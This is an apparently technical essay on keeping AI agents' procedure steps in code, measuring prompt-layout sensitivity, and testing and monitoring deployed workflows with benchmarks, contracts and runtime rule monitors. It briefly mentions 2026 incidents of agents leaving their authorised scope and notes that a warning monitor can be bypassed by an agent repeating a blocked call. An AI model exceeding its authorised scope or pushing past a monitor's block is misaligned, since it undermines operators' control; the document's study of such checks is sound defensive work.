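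Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that training methods of this kind commonly increase refusals, and cite work in which models learned superficial shortcuts instead of a real separation of roles. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels of authority, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. A company's agent may need to rank instructions from a regulator, a head office, a branch manager, a customer and several tools. Existing tests also don't closely match how such an agent works. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that even the tool tasks in IHEval, a widely used test of the hierarchy, supply the tool calls in advance instead of letting the model choose its own actions.

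### From sensitivity to an alignment limitation

The argument that these findings reveal a limit on alignment has four steps:

1. Moving or rewording a safety rule changes how often models obey it.
2. The rule's meaning and authority stay the same, so the change is a fault.
3. The fault lies in the weight that models give the rule, and not in parsing or memory.
4. Better training won't remove it.

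The first step has good support for formatting rules but much less for safety rules. Palisade's comparison comes closest to what the argument needs, but Gemma-4-31B followed safety rules consistently at every distance, which counts against a general claim. The second step fails for many of the experiments, because a stricter prompt requires different behaviour and moving a rule to the system prompt changes its authority. The second step holds where behaviour changes in the opposite direction from what the new prompt should produce, as with the Llama models.

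On the third step, the evidence points to different causes in different models, and sometimes in the same model at different distances. All of these causes reduce an operator's control, but only underweighting suggests that a model's priorities differ from the operator's. If a model misreads a limit, rewording the limit should come before trying to change the model's values. The fourth step has the least support, because models varied so widely in how well they followed the system prompt on the same test.

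AI agents left their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, but the incidents alone don't show that prompt structure was a cause. An agent may go out of bounds because nobody stated the boundary, because a sandbox was misconfigured, or because training rewarded it for finishing the task by any means. To show that structure mattered, investigators would have to run the task several times with the original prompt and several times with the same rule in a different place or layout, and find that the agent stayed within its limits more often with the changed prompt.

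## Keeping the order of steps in code instead of the prompt

A developer who can't rely on a model to keep its place in a procedure can have ordinary code do it. An orchestrator repeats four operations:

1. It stores the current step.
2. It sends the model only what that step needs.
3. It checks the model's output.
4. It selects the next step.

The five-question jumping prompt from RIFT becomes a short loop:

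```
questions = {1: "...", 2: "...", 3: "...", 4: "...", 5: "..."}
next_step = {1: 3, 2: 4, 3: 5, 4: None, 5: 2}

step, answers = 1, []
while step is not None:
    answer = ask_model(questions[step])
    if answer == "" or "," in answer:
        raise ValueError(f"unusable answer at step {step}")
    answers.append(answer)
    step = next_step[step]
print(", ".join(answers))
```

No arrows appear in the model's input. The program follows the path 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, so a developer could list the questions in any order without changing the result. The check rejects an empty answer or one with a comma, which would break the final list, but it doesn't test whether an answer is true.

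RIFT's single-question condition is close to this design, and gpt-oss-120b scored 84.83% there, against 13.9% on jumping prompts. About 30 points of this 71-point gain come from splitting up the long list, because the list lowered the model's score even when the questions ran in order. An orchestrator gets the whole gain because it removes both the list and the jumps.

The code guarantees only that the model works on the right question at the right time, and the model can still get individual steps wrong. At 84.83% accuracy per question, it would answer all five correctly in only about 44% of runs.

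*LLM-as-Code* objects in principle to letting a model choose the next step, and correctly points out that a better model would choose wrongly less often but could still do so. Few businesses need a guarantee against this, however. If a model chose the wrong next step once in 10,000 times, a 50-step procedure would depart from the correct sequence in about one run in 200, and mistakes within the steps would probably matter more.

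### What the loop costs

Looping over 155 questions in code takes 155 calls, instead of the single call needed when they are all in one prompt. At two seconds per call, the loop would take more than five minutes. The trivia questions don't depend on one another, so the program could make the calls in parallel and put the answers in order afterwards. It couldn't do this with the refund policy, because whether a manager has to approve the refund depends on the answer about damage.

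The overhead is smaller for agents, which usually call the model again after each tool result anyway. An orchestrator can even save tokens. If a policy has 20 steps of 100 tokens each, an agent that rereads the whole policy at every step processes 40,000 tokens of policy text, compared with 2,000 if it gets only the current step. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), which describes how to turn agents' work into fixed workflows, estimates 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents do the orchestrating, 1,000 to 5,000 when code sets the steps and a model only interprets or classifies, and none when code does everything.

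A more serious problem is the loss of shared context. Suppose a customer's first message says the handle came off, but at the question about damage, the orchestrator sends the model only the latest message. The customer then has to repeat the information, or the model has to guess. Sending the whole conversation fixes this but lengthens the prompt, so the developer has to decide what information each step needs.

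Splitting a task into steps can also cause errors when one step passes its output to the next. For example, one step may return "The answer is 42" when the next can read only "42". Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Search When You Can Transfer?*, studied a system in which a model writes whole workflows. When they removed the rules that specify each workflow's output format, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 82.0% to 77.9%.

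### Asking for 10 to 15 items in order

A loop would be most useful where a model struggles to follow the order of steps even in a linear prompt. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction following for businesses, tests whether models can follow such an order. A model plays a support agent that must collect 10 to 15 pieces of information, such as a name, an email address and a date of birth. It must ask for them in the exact order listed, one per turn, and ask nothing else. The same model plays the customer in a separate context. A program checks the result of each of the 200 trials.

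| Model | Trials passed, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 65.5 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 63.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.8 |

These scores are low for a task with no jumps, branches or difficult questions, but they can result from high accuracy on each item. With an average of 12.5 items per trial, a model that handles each item correctly 97.9% of the time would pass about 76% of trials, and one that does so 94.3% of the time would pass about 48%.

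Even when the steps are in the right order, a trial fails if the agent changes an answer when reporting it or if information leaks. Since the model plays both the agent and the customer, some failures may come from the customer saying too much. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these causes in their scores.

Reasoning made little difference here. For Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GPT-5.1, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of each model scored within about two points of each other, which is less than the margin of error for 200 trials. On RIFT's jumping prompts, though, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 scored four to five times as high as the non-reasoning versions. The best of RIFT's six models on jumping prompts, gpt-oss-120b, came last in this test. Following a path through one long prompt and keeping to a list over a conversation may be fairly separate skills. All the models tested are from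 2025, so newer ones may do better.

If code loops over the list of fields, the agent can't ask for the date of birth before the email address. The model only words each question and extracts the value from the reply. But a simple loop would also ask for the email address when the customer had already given it, a question the model might have skipped if it were choosing what to ask next.

### The whole procedure or one step at a time

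*Beyond IVR* (2026), a customer support benchmark, compares these arrangements most directly. Its static agent gets the entire operating procedure in one system prompt, along with every tool. Its dynamic agent gets one step at a time. After each tool call, an orchestrator uses the response and the procedure's conditions to determine the next step, then replaces the prompt and the available tools.

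Besides keeping the order of steps in code, the dynamic agent has a shorter prompt and fewer tools to choose from than the other agent. Testing a third agent with the whole procedure, all the tools, and a line of code-generated text naming the current step would help separate these effects. If it did as well as the dynamic agent, keeping track of the step in code would be what mattered.

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, report a large benefit from putting the order of steps in code. In their system, experts write the procedure as a program, and the model handles limited tasks within it but never chooses the order of steps. With Claude Sonnet 4, their system passed 35.56% of its tests, compared with 18.00% for an earlier system, ATLAS. Constraint violations fell from 275 to 11. The new system still failed nearly two thirds of the tests, so obeying the constraints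 was evidently not enough to pass. It also had the benefit of the experts' knowledge of the procedure, which ATLAS did not. Some of the gain might remain if the experts had written the same advice into a prompt.

A less rigid design leaves the agent in control but gives it directions. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) convert a company's policy into a graph of steps. After each customer message, a second model uses the graph and a saved record of progress to give the agent the next step the policy requires. They tested this on τ²-bench, whose tasks involve customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with GPT 5.4 as both the agent and the second model. Their measure, Pass^4, counts a task only if the agent completes it in all four runs.

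The average rose from 0.42 to 0.62, and the telecoms score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. If the average weights the three domains equally, the airline and shop scores rose by about 0.09 on average. Kang and colleagues describe telecoms as the domain with the most workflow structure, so the largest gain came where one would expect it. Some of the gain may come simply from having a second model check the agent's work. A control in which that model had the policy as plain text, without the graph or the record of progress, would show how much.

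The telecoms result is hard to reconcile with Dennis and colleagues' view that frontier models no longer need an orchestrator for conversations that follow a set procedure. GPT 5.4 is a 2026 model, and without help it completed fewer than one in five telecoms tasks every time. Both claims could be right for different procedures, since those in telecoms support may be longer or more complicated. But a company shouldn't assume that a recent model will follow a long procedure reliably just because it can follow a short one.

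### Templates that the model fills in

An orchestrator doesn't have to call the model at every step. Li and Fan (2026), in *RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)*, built a system that usually needs it only once per task. RFIA controls a vector network analyser, an instrument that sends radio signals into a device and measures what comes back or passes through. A user might ask it to find the frequency at which an antenna resonates. The system then does the following:

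1. The model turns the request into a structured record of the type of task, the parameters and any safety concerns. It isn't allowed to write instrument commands.
2. The planner selects a validated template and fills in the parameters. Any loops and conditions are already in the template.
3. The planner checks the result against the instrument's current state and the safety rules.
4. Ordinary code carries out the template one step at a time. Before each step it checks that the conditions are right, and afterwards it checks the result, for example by reading the setting back from the instrument.
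5. If a check fails, the code stops and reports the error. Otherwise it updates its record of the instrument's state and continues.

A refund agent built this way might return only `{"template": "refund", "order_id": 8812, "complaint": "damaged"}`. The shop's code would then run the steps in a fixed order, so a change in the layout of the refund policy couldn't affect that order.

Li and Fan tested 16 requests, from setting a frequency to estimating the paths a signal takes through a channel. The system handled all 16 correctly with both MiniMax-M2.7, which has about 230 billion parameters, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. In the antenna task, the code scanned a wide range, found the lowest point, and scanned again over narrower ranges. The log contains 47 step evaluations from this one request. Planning took an average of 14 seconds with MiniMax and 11 with Qwen, mostly because of the cloud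 service.

For comparison, they had MiniMax write the instrument commands itself. Eight of the 16 results were usable as written, and two more became usable after corrections or repeated attempts. This looks like a clear win for templates, but the causes of the other six failures complicate it:

- Two broke safety rules. One deleted the instrument's calibration, and the other set its power too high. The model had no access to those rules.
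- Two relied on the model's own reading of the signals, because it had no analysis tools.
- Two lost track of feedback or timing between measurements.

Only the last pair clearly concerns control flow. A fairer comparison would have used a model that had the same rules and tools but chose its own steps. Li and Fan also wrote both the templates and the test requests, so the perfect score doesn't show how often other people's requests would fit a template. New kinds of loop have to be added and validated before anyone can use them.

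Code can also apply a rule in a way nobody wanted. When one user asked for 25 dBm of power, above the limit of 10, the planner lowered the setting to 10 and continued. A refund system that did the same would pay $200 on a $250 claim without asking the manager.

### How people build workflows now

Many developers already keep at least some of the control flow outside the model. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public workflows from n8n, where users connect models, apps and logic in a visual editor. Only 23.27% were strictly linear. Another 22.32% had branches that later merged, 18.92% had loops, and 18.74% consisted of several separate parts.

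The n8n software follows the connections, so a branch in the diagram is a branch in code. These figures therefore don't mean that three quarters of the workflows expose a model to a jumping prompt. But a single box can contain an agent with a long procedure in its prompt, which a study of the connections can't detect.

Tang and colleagues also looked at what comes immediately before and after each model step. The most common arrangement, at 27.11%, puts the model between two logic steps, though "logic" includes simple reformatting as well as conditions and filters. The arrangement still resembles the refund program, where code looks up the order, the model judges the damage, and code calculates the payment.

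One of their examples processes invoices that users upload to Slack, a workplace chat service. Software extracts the text, and a Claude model picks out fields such as the supplier and the amount due. Code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates, compares the invoice with a database, and chooses what to do next. A person decides ambiguous cases. The amounts the model extracts affect which steps run, but the model never chooses a step. If it reads $90 as $900, every later step can run correctly on the wrong number, and the format and duplicate checks wouldn't catch the error.

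Such safeguards are uncommon. About 30% of the workflows had built-in error handling, and only 11% had error handling that Tang and colleagues could link to a model's output. In 26.52%, the model's output could reach an outside service, such as email, with no logic or approval step that their analysis could detect. Only 2.78% had a human approval step before such an action. Even this figure may overstate how common approval is, because a workflow counted if at least one path had the step.

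The collection consists of public templates, many of which may be tutorials or demonstrations, and companies' private workflows could have more checks. The files also don't show how any workflow performs. They do show that moving the order of steps into code doesn't by itself lead people to check what the model produces.

### When a model designs the workflow

The main objection to orchestrators is that someone has to design the workflow. Writing `next_step` for five questions takes a minute, but converting a forty-page policy takes time and a good understanding of the business. A model could do this work too, but if its design depends on how someone phrases the request, the sensitivity moves from running the procedure to designing it.

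In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this problem. They wrote five variants of each of 1,255 tasks in programming, mathematics and question answering: one with added requirements, one paraphrase, and three with light, moderate or heavy noise. The noise replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps 20% to 80% of the words but leaves the ones essential to the task unchanged. Each task and its variants form a cluster, for a total of 7,530 requests. Five of the researchers checked the clusters by hand over two months.

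To compare two workflows, their method first matches steps with similar meanings. It then computes two scores. The node score depends on l, the largest number of matched steps that appear in the same relative order in both workflows. If the workflows have m and n steps, then

F_node = 2l / (m + n).

The graph score compares dependencies. A pair (u, v) counts if the workflow has a path from u to v, even through other steps. If the two workflows have a and b such pairs, with c in common, then

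F_graph = 2c / (a + b).

The refund policy can be written as a chain of five steps: look up the order, check the date, ask about damage, ask the manager, pay. A reworded request might produce a workflow that leaves out asking the manager. That workflow has four of the five steps, so F_node = 8/9, or 0.89. Those four steps keep their original order, so all 6 of their ordered pairs are among the original chain's 10, and F_graph = 12/16, or 0.75. Another request might produce a workflow that keeps all five steps but asks about damage before checking the date.

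| Change to the refund workflow | Node score | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the manager's approval | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Asks about damage before checking the date | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The node score is higher for the workflow that pays large refunds without approval than for one that only asks a question early. The graph score ranks them correctly, but neither score distinguishes dangerous changes from harmless ones in general. Both scores also measure agreement with the workflow the same system produced from the original request, rather than quality, so a system that always produced the same useless workflow would score 1.

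The table gives the average of the two scores for three systems. AFlow searches for one workflow to use on a family of tasks, while ScoreFlow and RobustFlow write one for each request.

| Change to the request | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Added requirements | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
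| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

In the first row, where nothing changes, ScoreFlow already falls 0.19 short of perfect agreement, and paraphrasing lowers it by only another 0.08. Much of what looks like sensitivity to wording is therefore ordinary variation between runs, even though Xu and colleagues set every temperature to zero. AFlow recovers under heavy noise, but they suggest that this is because it falls back on a generic workflow when it can't identify the details of the task.

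Adding a requirement to a request isn't really rewording it. If the request now asks for a particular output format, an extra formatting step may be correct, but the scores would still penalise it.

### Training a generator to be consistent

RobustFlow gets its higher scores from two stages of training. In the first, the generator learns to produce the same reference workflow from every wording of a request. In the second, called self-consistency preference optimisation, it learns from its own attempts:

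1. The generator writes several workflows for each of the six wordings in a cluster.
2. The system merges identical workflows and counts how often each one occurred.
3. It runs the workflows and gives each a quality score s between 0 and 1, such as the share of programming tests passed.
4. It picks the workflow w with the highest value of s(w) + λv(w)/|Y|, where v is the number of times w occurred, |Y| is the total number of attempts, and λ is a weight. Frequency is meant only to break ties in quality.
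5. Training makes the winner more likely, and lower-ranked workflows less likely, for all six wordings.

The result averages about 0.82 across the five kinds of change. On question-answering tasks, it also scored 0.79 on deliberately difficult paraphrases and 0.96 on format changes, neither of which was in its training.

Xu and colleagues tested the two stages separately on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The last column gives the percentage of problems the workflows solved.

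| Training | Node score | Graph score | Solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.58 | 71.3 |
| First stage only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 83.9 |
| Second stage only | 0.76 | 0.79 | 75.1 |
| First stage, then training on quality alone | 0.49 | 0.53 | 86.8 |
| Both stages | 0.88 | 0.85 | 81.9 |

Training on quality alone produced the best but least consistent workflows. This makes sense if a problem has several good solutions, since nothing then pushes the generator toward one of them. The result also casts some doubt on consistency as a goal. A customer who gets a correct refund may not care whether the next customer's workflow has the same structure.

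Consistency came with drawbacks in the full comparison too. RobustFlow's overall task score was 87.79, 6.92 points below the best rival's, and its workflows used nearly twice as many tokens to run as ScoreFlow's. Xu and colleagues reply that rivals often leave out verification and error handling, which standard tests don't reward. That could justify a lower score, but to show that the extra steps help, they would need a test that includes errors to recover from.

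### The shape of the examples

Du and colleagues altered the example workflows given to a model to see what it learns from them when it designs a new one. Their system, SWIFT, prompts GPT-4o-mini with design rules drawn from earlier searches and example workflows from other tasks, and the model writes a complete workflow in one call. GSM8K and MATH are mathematics tests, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. All figures are percentages.

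| Examples | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.31 | 55.14 | 95.42 | 83.28 | 82.04 |
| Random names for operations | 89.67 | 49.59 | 91.60 | 77.51 | 77.09 |
| Shuffled lines of code | 89.38 | 0.00 | 89.31 | 69.50 | 62.05 |
| No examples | 91.19 | 2.47 | 84.73 | 72.43 | 62.71 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the generator learns the shape of a workflow (which step feeds which) much more than the names of its operations. They report that giving the operations random names lowers scores by less than 5 points on every benchmark, but their table shows drops of 5.6 points on MATH and 5.8 on MBPP.

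The conclusion depends heavily on MATH. GPT-4o-mini solves 46% of those problems without a workflow, so a score of zero can't be due to poor reasoning. The workflow probably crashed or returned answers that the grader couldn't read. Without MATH, random names lowered scores by 4.7 points on average and shuffled lines lowered them by 8.3. On GSM8K the two did equally well, and both did worse than no examples. The effect is still in the direction that Du and colleagues claim, but it is much smaller than the averages that include MATH suggest.

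Shuffling the lines of a program changes what it does, so this isn't structural sensitivity in RIFT's sense. It does mean a developer who asks a model to design a workflow should take more care over the order of steps in the examples than over their names.

### Designing once

A workflow generator's sensitivity to phrasing matters more the more often the generator runs. If a system writes a new workflow for every request, as ScoreFlow and RobustFlow do, each customer's phrasing could affect which checks take place. If a model instead designs the refund workflow once, every customer gets the same steps, and a manager can read the workflow and fix a missing approval step before anyone uses it.

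*Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a system in which an agent explores the available tools, reads their schemas and writes a blueprint. A workflow engine can then run the blueprint any number of times without calling a model. The paper compares this to compiling a program once instead of interpreting it line by line on each run.

In *Progressive Crystallization*, an agent first handles the work itself. Software then recovers the procedure from records of the agent's runs and turns proven paths into code. This avoids designing a procedure from scratch, but the records contain only what has already happened. If none of the recorded refunds exceeded $200, the extracted workflow may have no approval step for larger refunds.

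### Fixed procedures and open-ended tasks

Fixing the order of steps in code suits tasks whose stages are known in advance. In customs classification, for example, officials assign each product a chapter, then a heading, then a subheading. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) fixes those stages in code and lets the model reason, check itself and recover from errors within each one. It cites lower variance, easier debugging and tighter cost control as the usual arguments for this approach when the stages are stable and known.

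The refund policy also qualifies for keeping the order of steps in code. It has few branches, its conditions are mostly numbers that code can compare exactly, and a payment made out of order costs money.

A developer can't fix the steps of an open-ended research task in code. An agent looking for an obscure fact on the web doesn't know in advance which pages exist or where they will lead, and there are too many possibilities to write a branch for each. Letting the model choose the steps allows it to follow unexpected leads, but also to drift off task. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* accepts that model-controlled designs suit open-ended or exploratory tasks, but notes that small variations in a model's output can send such a system down very different paths.

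Many jobs include some steps that need a fixed order and others that don't. A customer may describe a problem that the shop's policies don't cover, and the model should be free to ask questions and look things up in whatever order makes sense. The shop can still write the payment function so that it rejects any amount above $200 unless the database contains a manager's approval. This check takes a few lines of code, needs no workflow diagram, and applies however the agent reached the payment step.

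## Testing and monitoring deployed workflows

A check inside the payment function protects only one action. The shop also needs to know whether editing its refund policy makes the agent refuse valid claims, and whether the agent still performs its steps in the right order months after release.

### A prompt edit that passed its tests

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how a developer can miss a harmful prompt edit. On 16 April 2026, the company added a line to its coding agent's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. While investigating complaints about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and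 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

The complaints had two other causes, a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from this line. The edit also changed what the prompt asked for, so it isn't a case of structural sensitivity. But developers would need the same kind of tests to detect a harmful reordering, and a small drop in performance is easy to miss. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually.

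### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of requests correctly and the shop wants to notice if a new layout lowers this to 90%. The standard formula for the number of runs of each version is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting z_α to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The shop then needs 341 runs of each version. With 50 runs of each, it would miss the fall about three times in four. To detect a fall from 95% to 92%, it would need about 830 runs of each.

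These figures are somewhat pessimistic if the shop repeats a fixed set of requests, because some requests always succeed and others always fail. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. It would have been 2.1 points if every task had independently had a 34.4% chance of success in each run. Even so, the best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so comparing versions on a single run each can easily mislead.

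Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero. With one set of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature zero, compared with 31.4% at its recommended setting. The shop should test with the settings it will use in deployment.

### A plan for the refund agent

The shop could choose 40 past requests that cover every branch of the policy and run each one ten times per version. A run passes if the database ends up in the right state and any approval came before the payment.

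| Version | What changes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | – | 400 |
| Current prompt, second batch | Nothing | 400 |
| Reordered policy | Written order of the steps, with pointers that keep the path the same | 400 |
| Reordered tools | Order of the tool descriptions | 400 |
| Reworded policy | Wording only | 400 |

The second batch of runs with the current prompt shows how much outcomes vary when nothing has changed. The shop then compares the versions request by request, since the average can stay the same while failures move from one customer to another. Chance alone would produce a drop as large as ten passes in ten to six in ten at most about 4% of the time. But 40 requests and three changed versions make 120 comparisons, so up to five such drops could be due to chance. The shop should rerun those requests before anyone edits the policy.

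It should also count the requests that pass all ten runs. In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving a task on a single attempt but was expected to solve only 15.5% of the tasks on all five of five attempts.

The cost of 2,000 runs is hard to estimate in general. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on testing agents, puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, and at that rate this plan would cost $10,000 to $30,000. The report's own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about 3 cents each, and a refund request would probably cost closer to 3 cents than to $5.

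A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, can reduce the cost of testing. Suppose the shop knows from long experience that the current version succeeds 95% of the time. It runs the new version and keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. The shop rejects the new version if the score reaches 16 and accepts it if the score falls below 0.21. Four failures in a row are enough to reject it, and 29 successes in a row are enough to accept it. On average the sequential test takes roughly 80 to 100 runs, while a test with a fixed number of runs against a known rate takes about 150.

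Bhardwaj reports that sequential testing saved 78% in his experiments. He also recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide, which is better than passing a test because it found no significant drop. He claims a further saving, of 100%, from reanalysing recorded runs. Reanalysis can reveal past violations, but runs recorded with the old prompt can't show what the agent will do with a new one.

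### When two versions are the same task

These comparisons mean little if a variant has changed the task, as some of the Princeton study's paraphrases may have done. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose writing an executable contract, which states what must stay fixed, and checking every variant against it before an agent runs. In their main example, an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. A changed version z′ of the original z is valid if it passes four checks:

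Valid(z → z′) = K ∧ L ∧ SameTask ∧ F.

- K: the variant is well formed, with no required field missing.
- L: the edit changes only what the contract allows.
- SameTask: the protected facts (such as the amount), the protected relations (such as which payee the invoice names) and the authorised outcome are all unchanged.
- F: at least one accepted route still leads to the original outcome.

A contract for variants of the refund policy might contain the following (an invented adaptation):

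```
must_not_change = {
    "refund_window_days": 30,
    "approval_needed_above": 200,
    "deduction_if_undamaged": 10,
    "before_payment": ["date check", "damage question",
                       "approval if needed"],
}
may_change = ["order of sections", "wording", "order of tools"]
task_complete = "one refund of the correct amount, or a refusal"
```

Two common alternatives need less work. A schema check only confirms that the data has the right fields and types. An embedding check converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together, and accepts a variant if it falls within a set distance of the original. Shahriyar and colleagues chose that distance so that 95% of harmless edits in a development set would pass, then tried four embedding models.

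| Change to the task | Schema check | Embedding check | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading note in the note field | Accepts | Rejects 24–45% | Accepts |
| A different payee or similar change of fact | Accepts | Accepts 75–100% | Rejects |
| A required field deleted | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

A misleading note is a fair test of the agent because it doesn't change the correct payment. But adding one can change the text more than replacing the payee, which does change the correct payment. The refund policy would probably have the same problem, because changing "30 days" to "60 days" alters one character, while reordering the policy moves whole paragraphs.

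Replaying a saved solution is no substitute either. Of 96 variants of payment, scheduling and similar tasks, 64 were valid, but the saved calls worked on only 32 of those. The other 32 disabled or renamed the usual route but kept an approved backup. The saved calls also worked on 16 variants that changed which outcomes counted as success.

The choice of check can change how a model is judged. Mistral-7B appeared to be misled on all 64 test tasks under one embedding rule. Shahriyar and colleagues emphasise that the number falls to 26 when they add the contract, but this figure leaves out valid notes that the embedding rule rejects. With the contract alone, the number is 48.

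Whether a variant counts as valid also depends on what the contract's writer chose to protect. When the researchers judged 192 variants, 80 were valid under a contract that accepted either payment route, and 128 were valid when the contract also ignored the recipient. A shop that forgot to protect the $200 limit could accept a policy with a $2,000 limit as the same task.

The method works best on structured records and can't determine whether two paragraphs of prose mean the same thing. For tests of order, the shop can avoid this problem by having code generate each layout from one list of steps, much as RIFT did with its questions. A person still has to read the reworded versions to check that their meaning hasn't changed.

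### All 24 orders of four actions

A tester who tries only two layouts may happen to choose two that work equally well. If the list is short, the tester can try every order. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) did this with four actions an agent could take after a tool call timed out: retry, stop, wait, or leave the matter unresolved. They gave two models all 24 orders on four software tasks, with and without a line describing the evidence as weak, and ran each combination twice, for a total of 768 decisions. The table shows how often the models chose to retry.

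| Model and prompt | Retry listed first | Retry listed later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, with the line | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, without it | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, with the line | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4, without it | 58% | 85% |

Both models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was the first option listed. Most of the effect came from two tasks. When the task was to post a review comment, GPT-5.4 without the extra line retried in 1 of 12 decisions when retrying was listed first and in 24 of 36 when it was listed later. When the task was to create a release, the order made almost no difference.

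Liu, Liu and Lu's statistical analysis is also a useful model. They averaged the results within each order, because eight decisions made under the same order aren't eight independent pieces of evidence about position. They then compared the six orders that began with retry against every possible choice of six orders from the 24. All four differences were significant, though they added this test after seeing the original results.

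The experiment doesn't show which behaviour is better, because the prompts left it unclear whether the original call might still go through. It also concerns a list of options, not steps in a procedure, and both models ran without reasoning.

A companion experiment gave models a full explanation and an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. GPT-5.6 Terra retried safely in every case. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called a useless second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The second name implies that the key is meant for recovery, so the difference isn't purely due to paraphrase sensitivity.

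Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as the list grows. Five items have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. A smaller test rotates the list so that each item appears once in each position, which takes only five versions for the five-step refund policy. Liu, Liu and Lu had already found the lower retry rate in a rotation study with four orders before they tested all 24.

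### Checking the order during operation

Tests can't cover every request, so the shop also needs to check what the released agent does. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes an established method from business process analysis, which compares a log of actions with a model of the intended process and reports where they differ. Runtime verification can apply such rules while a system is running. For the refund agent, one rule would be

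G[pay(order, amount) ∧ amount > 200 → O approved(order, amount)].

G means "at every point in the run", and O means "at some earlier point". If the order and the amount were left out, a manager's approval of a $250 refund could allow a $2,500 refund for somebody else.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used rules of this kind to test seven models on procedures that needed 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Each model ran unaided and in two monitored settings. In the "warning" setting, the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule but let it through if the model repeated it. In the "stopping" setting, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Compliance is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. All figures are percentages.

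| Model | Correct answers, unaided | Sequence checks passed, unaided | Compliance, unaided | Compliance, warning | Compliance, stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9 | 62.2 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4 | 15.3 | 73.5 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6 | 11.9 | 59.6 | 86.7 | 53.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8 | 29.2 | 78.9 | 96.1 | 87.7 |
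| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3 | 68.6 | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5 | 11.1 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 62.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the order of its calls. Testing only final answers would miss nearly all of these ordering failures. Some may have been harmless, because the rules came from one reference run per task, and models sometimes sent calls together that the reference run made one at a time. A team should write rules only for orderings that matter, such as approval before payment.

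Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. Elkoussy and Perez say stopping was the worst setting for four models, though their scores show this for only three. Even so, a warning isn't enough protection for a large payment if the agent can override it by repeating the call.

### False alarms and where to stop

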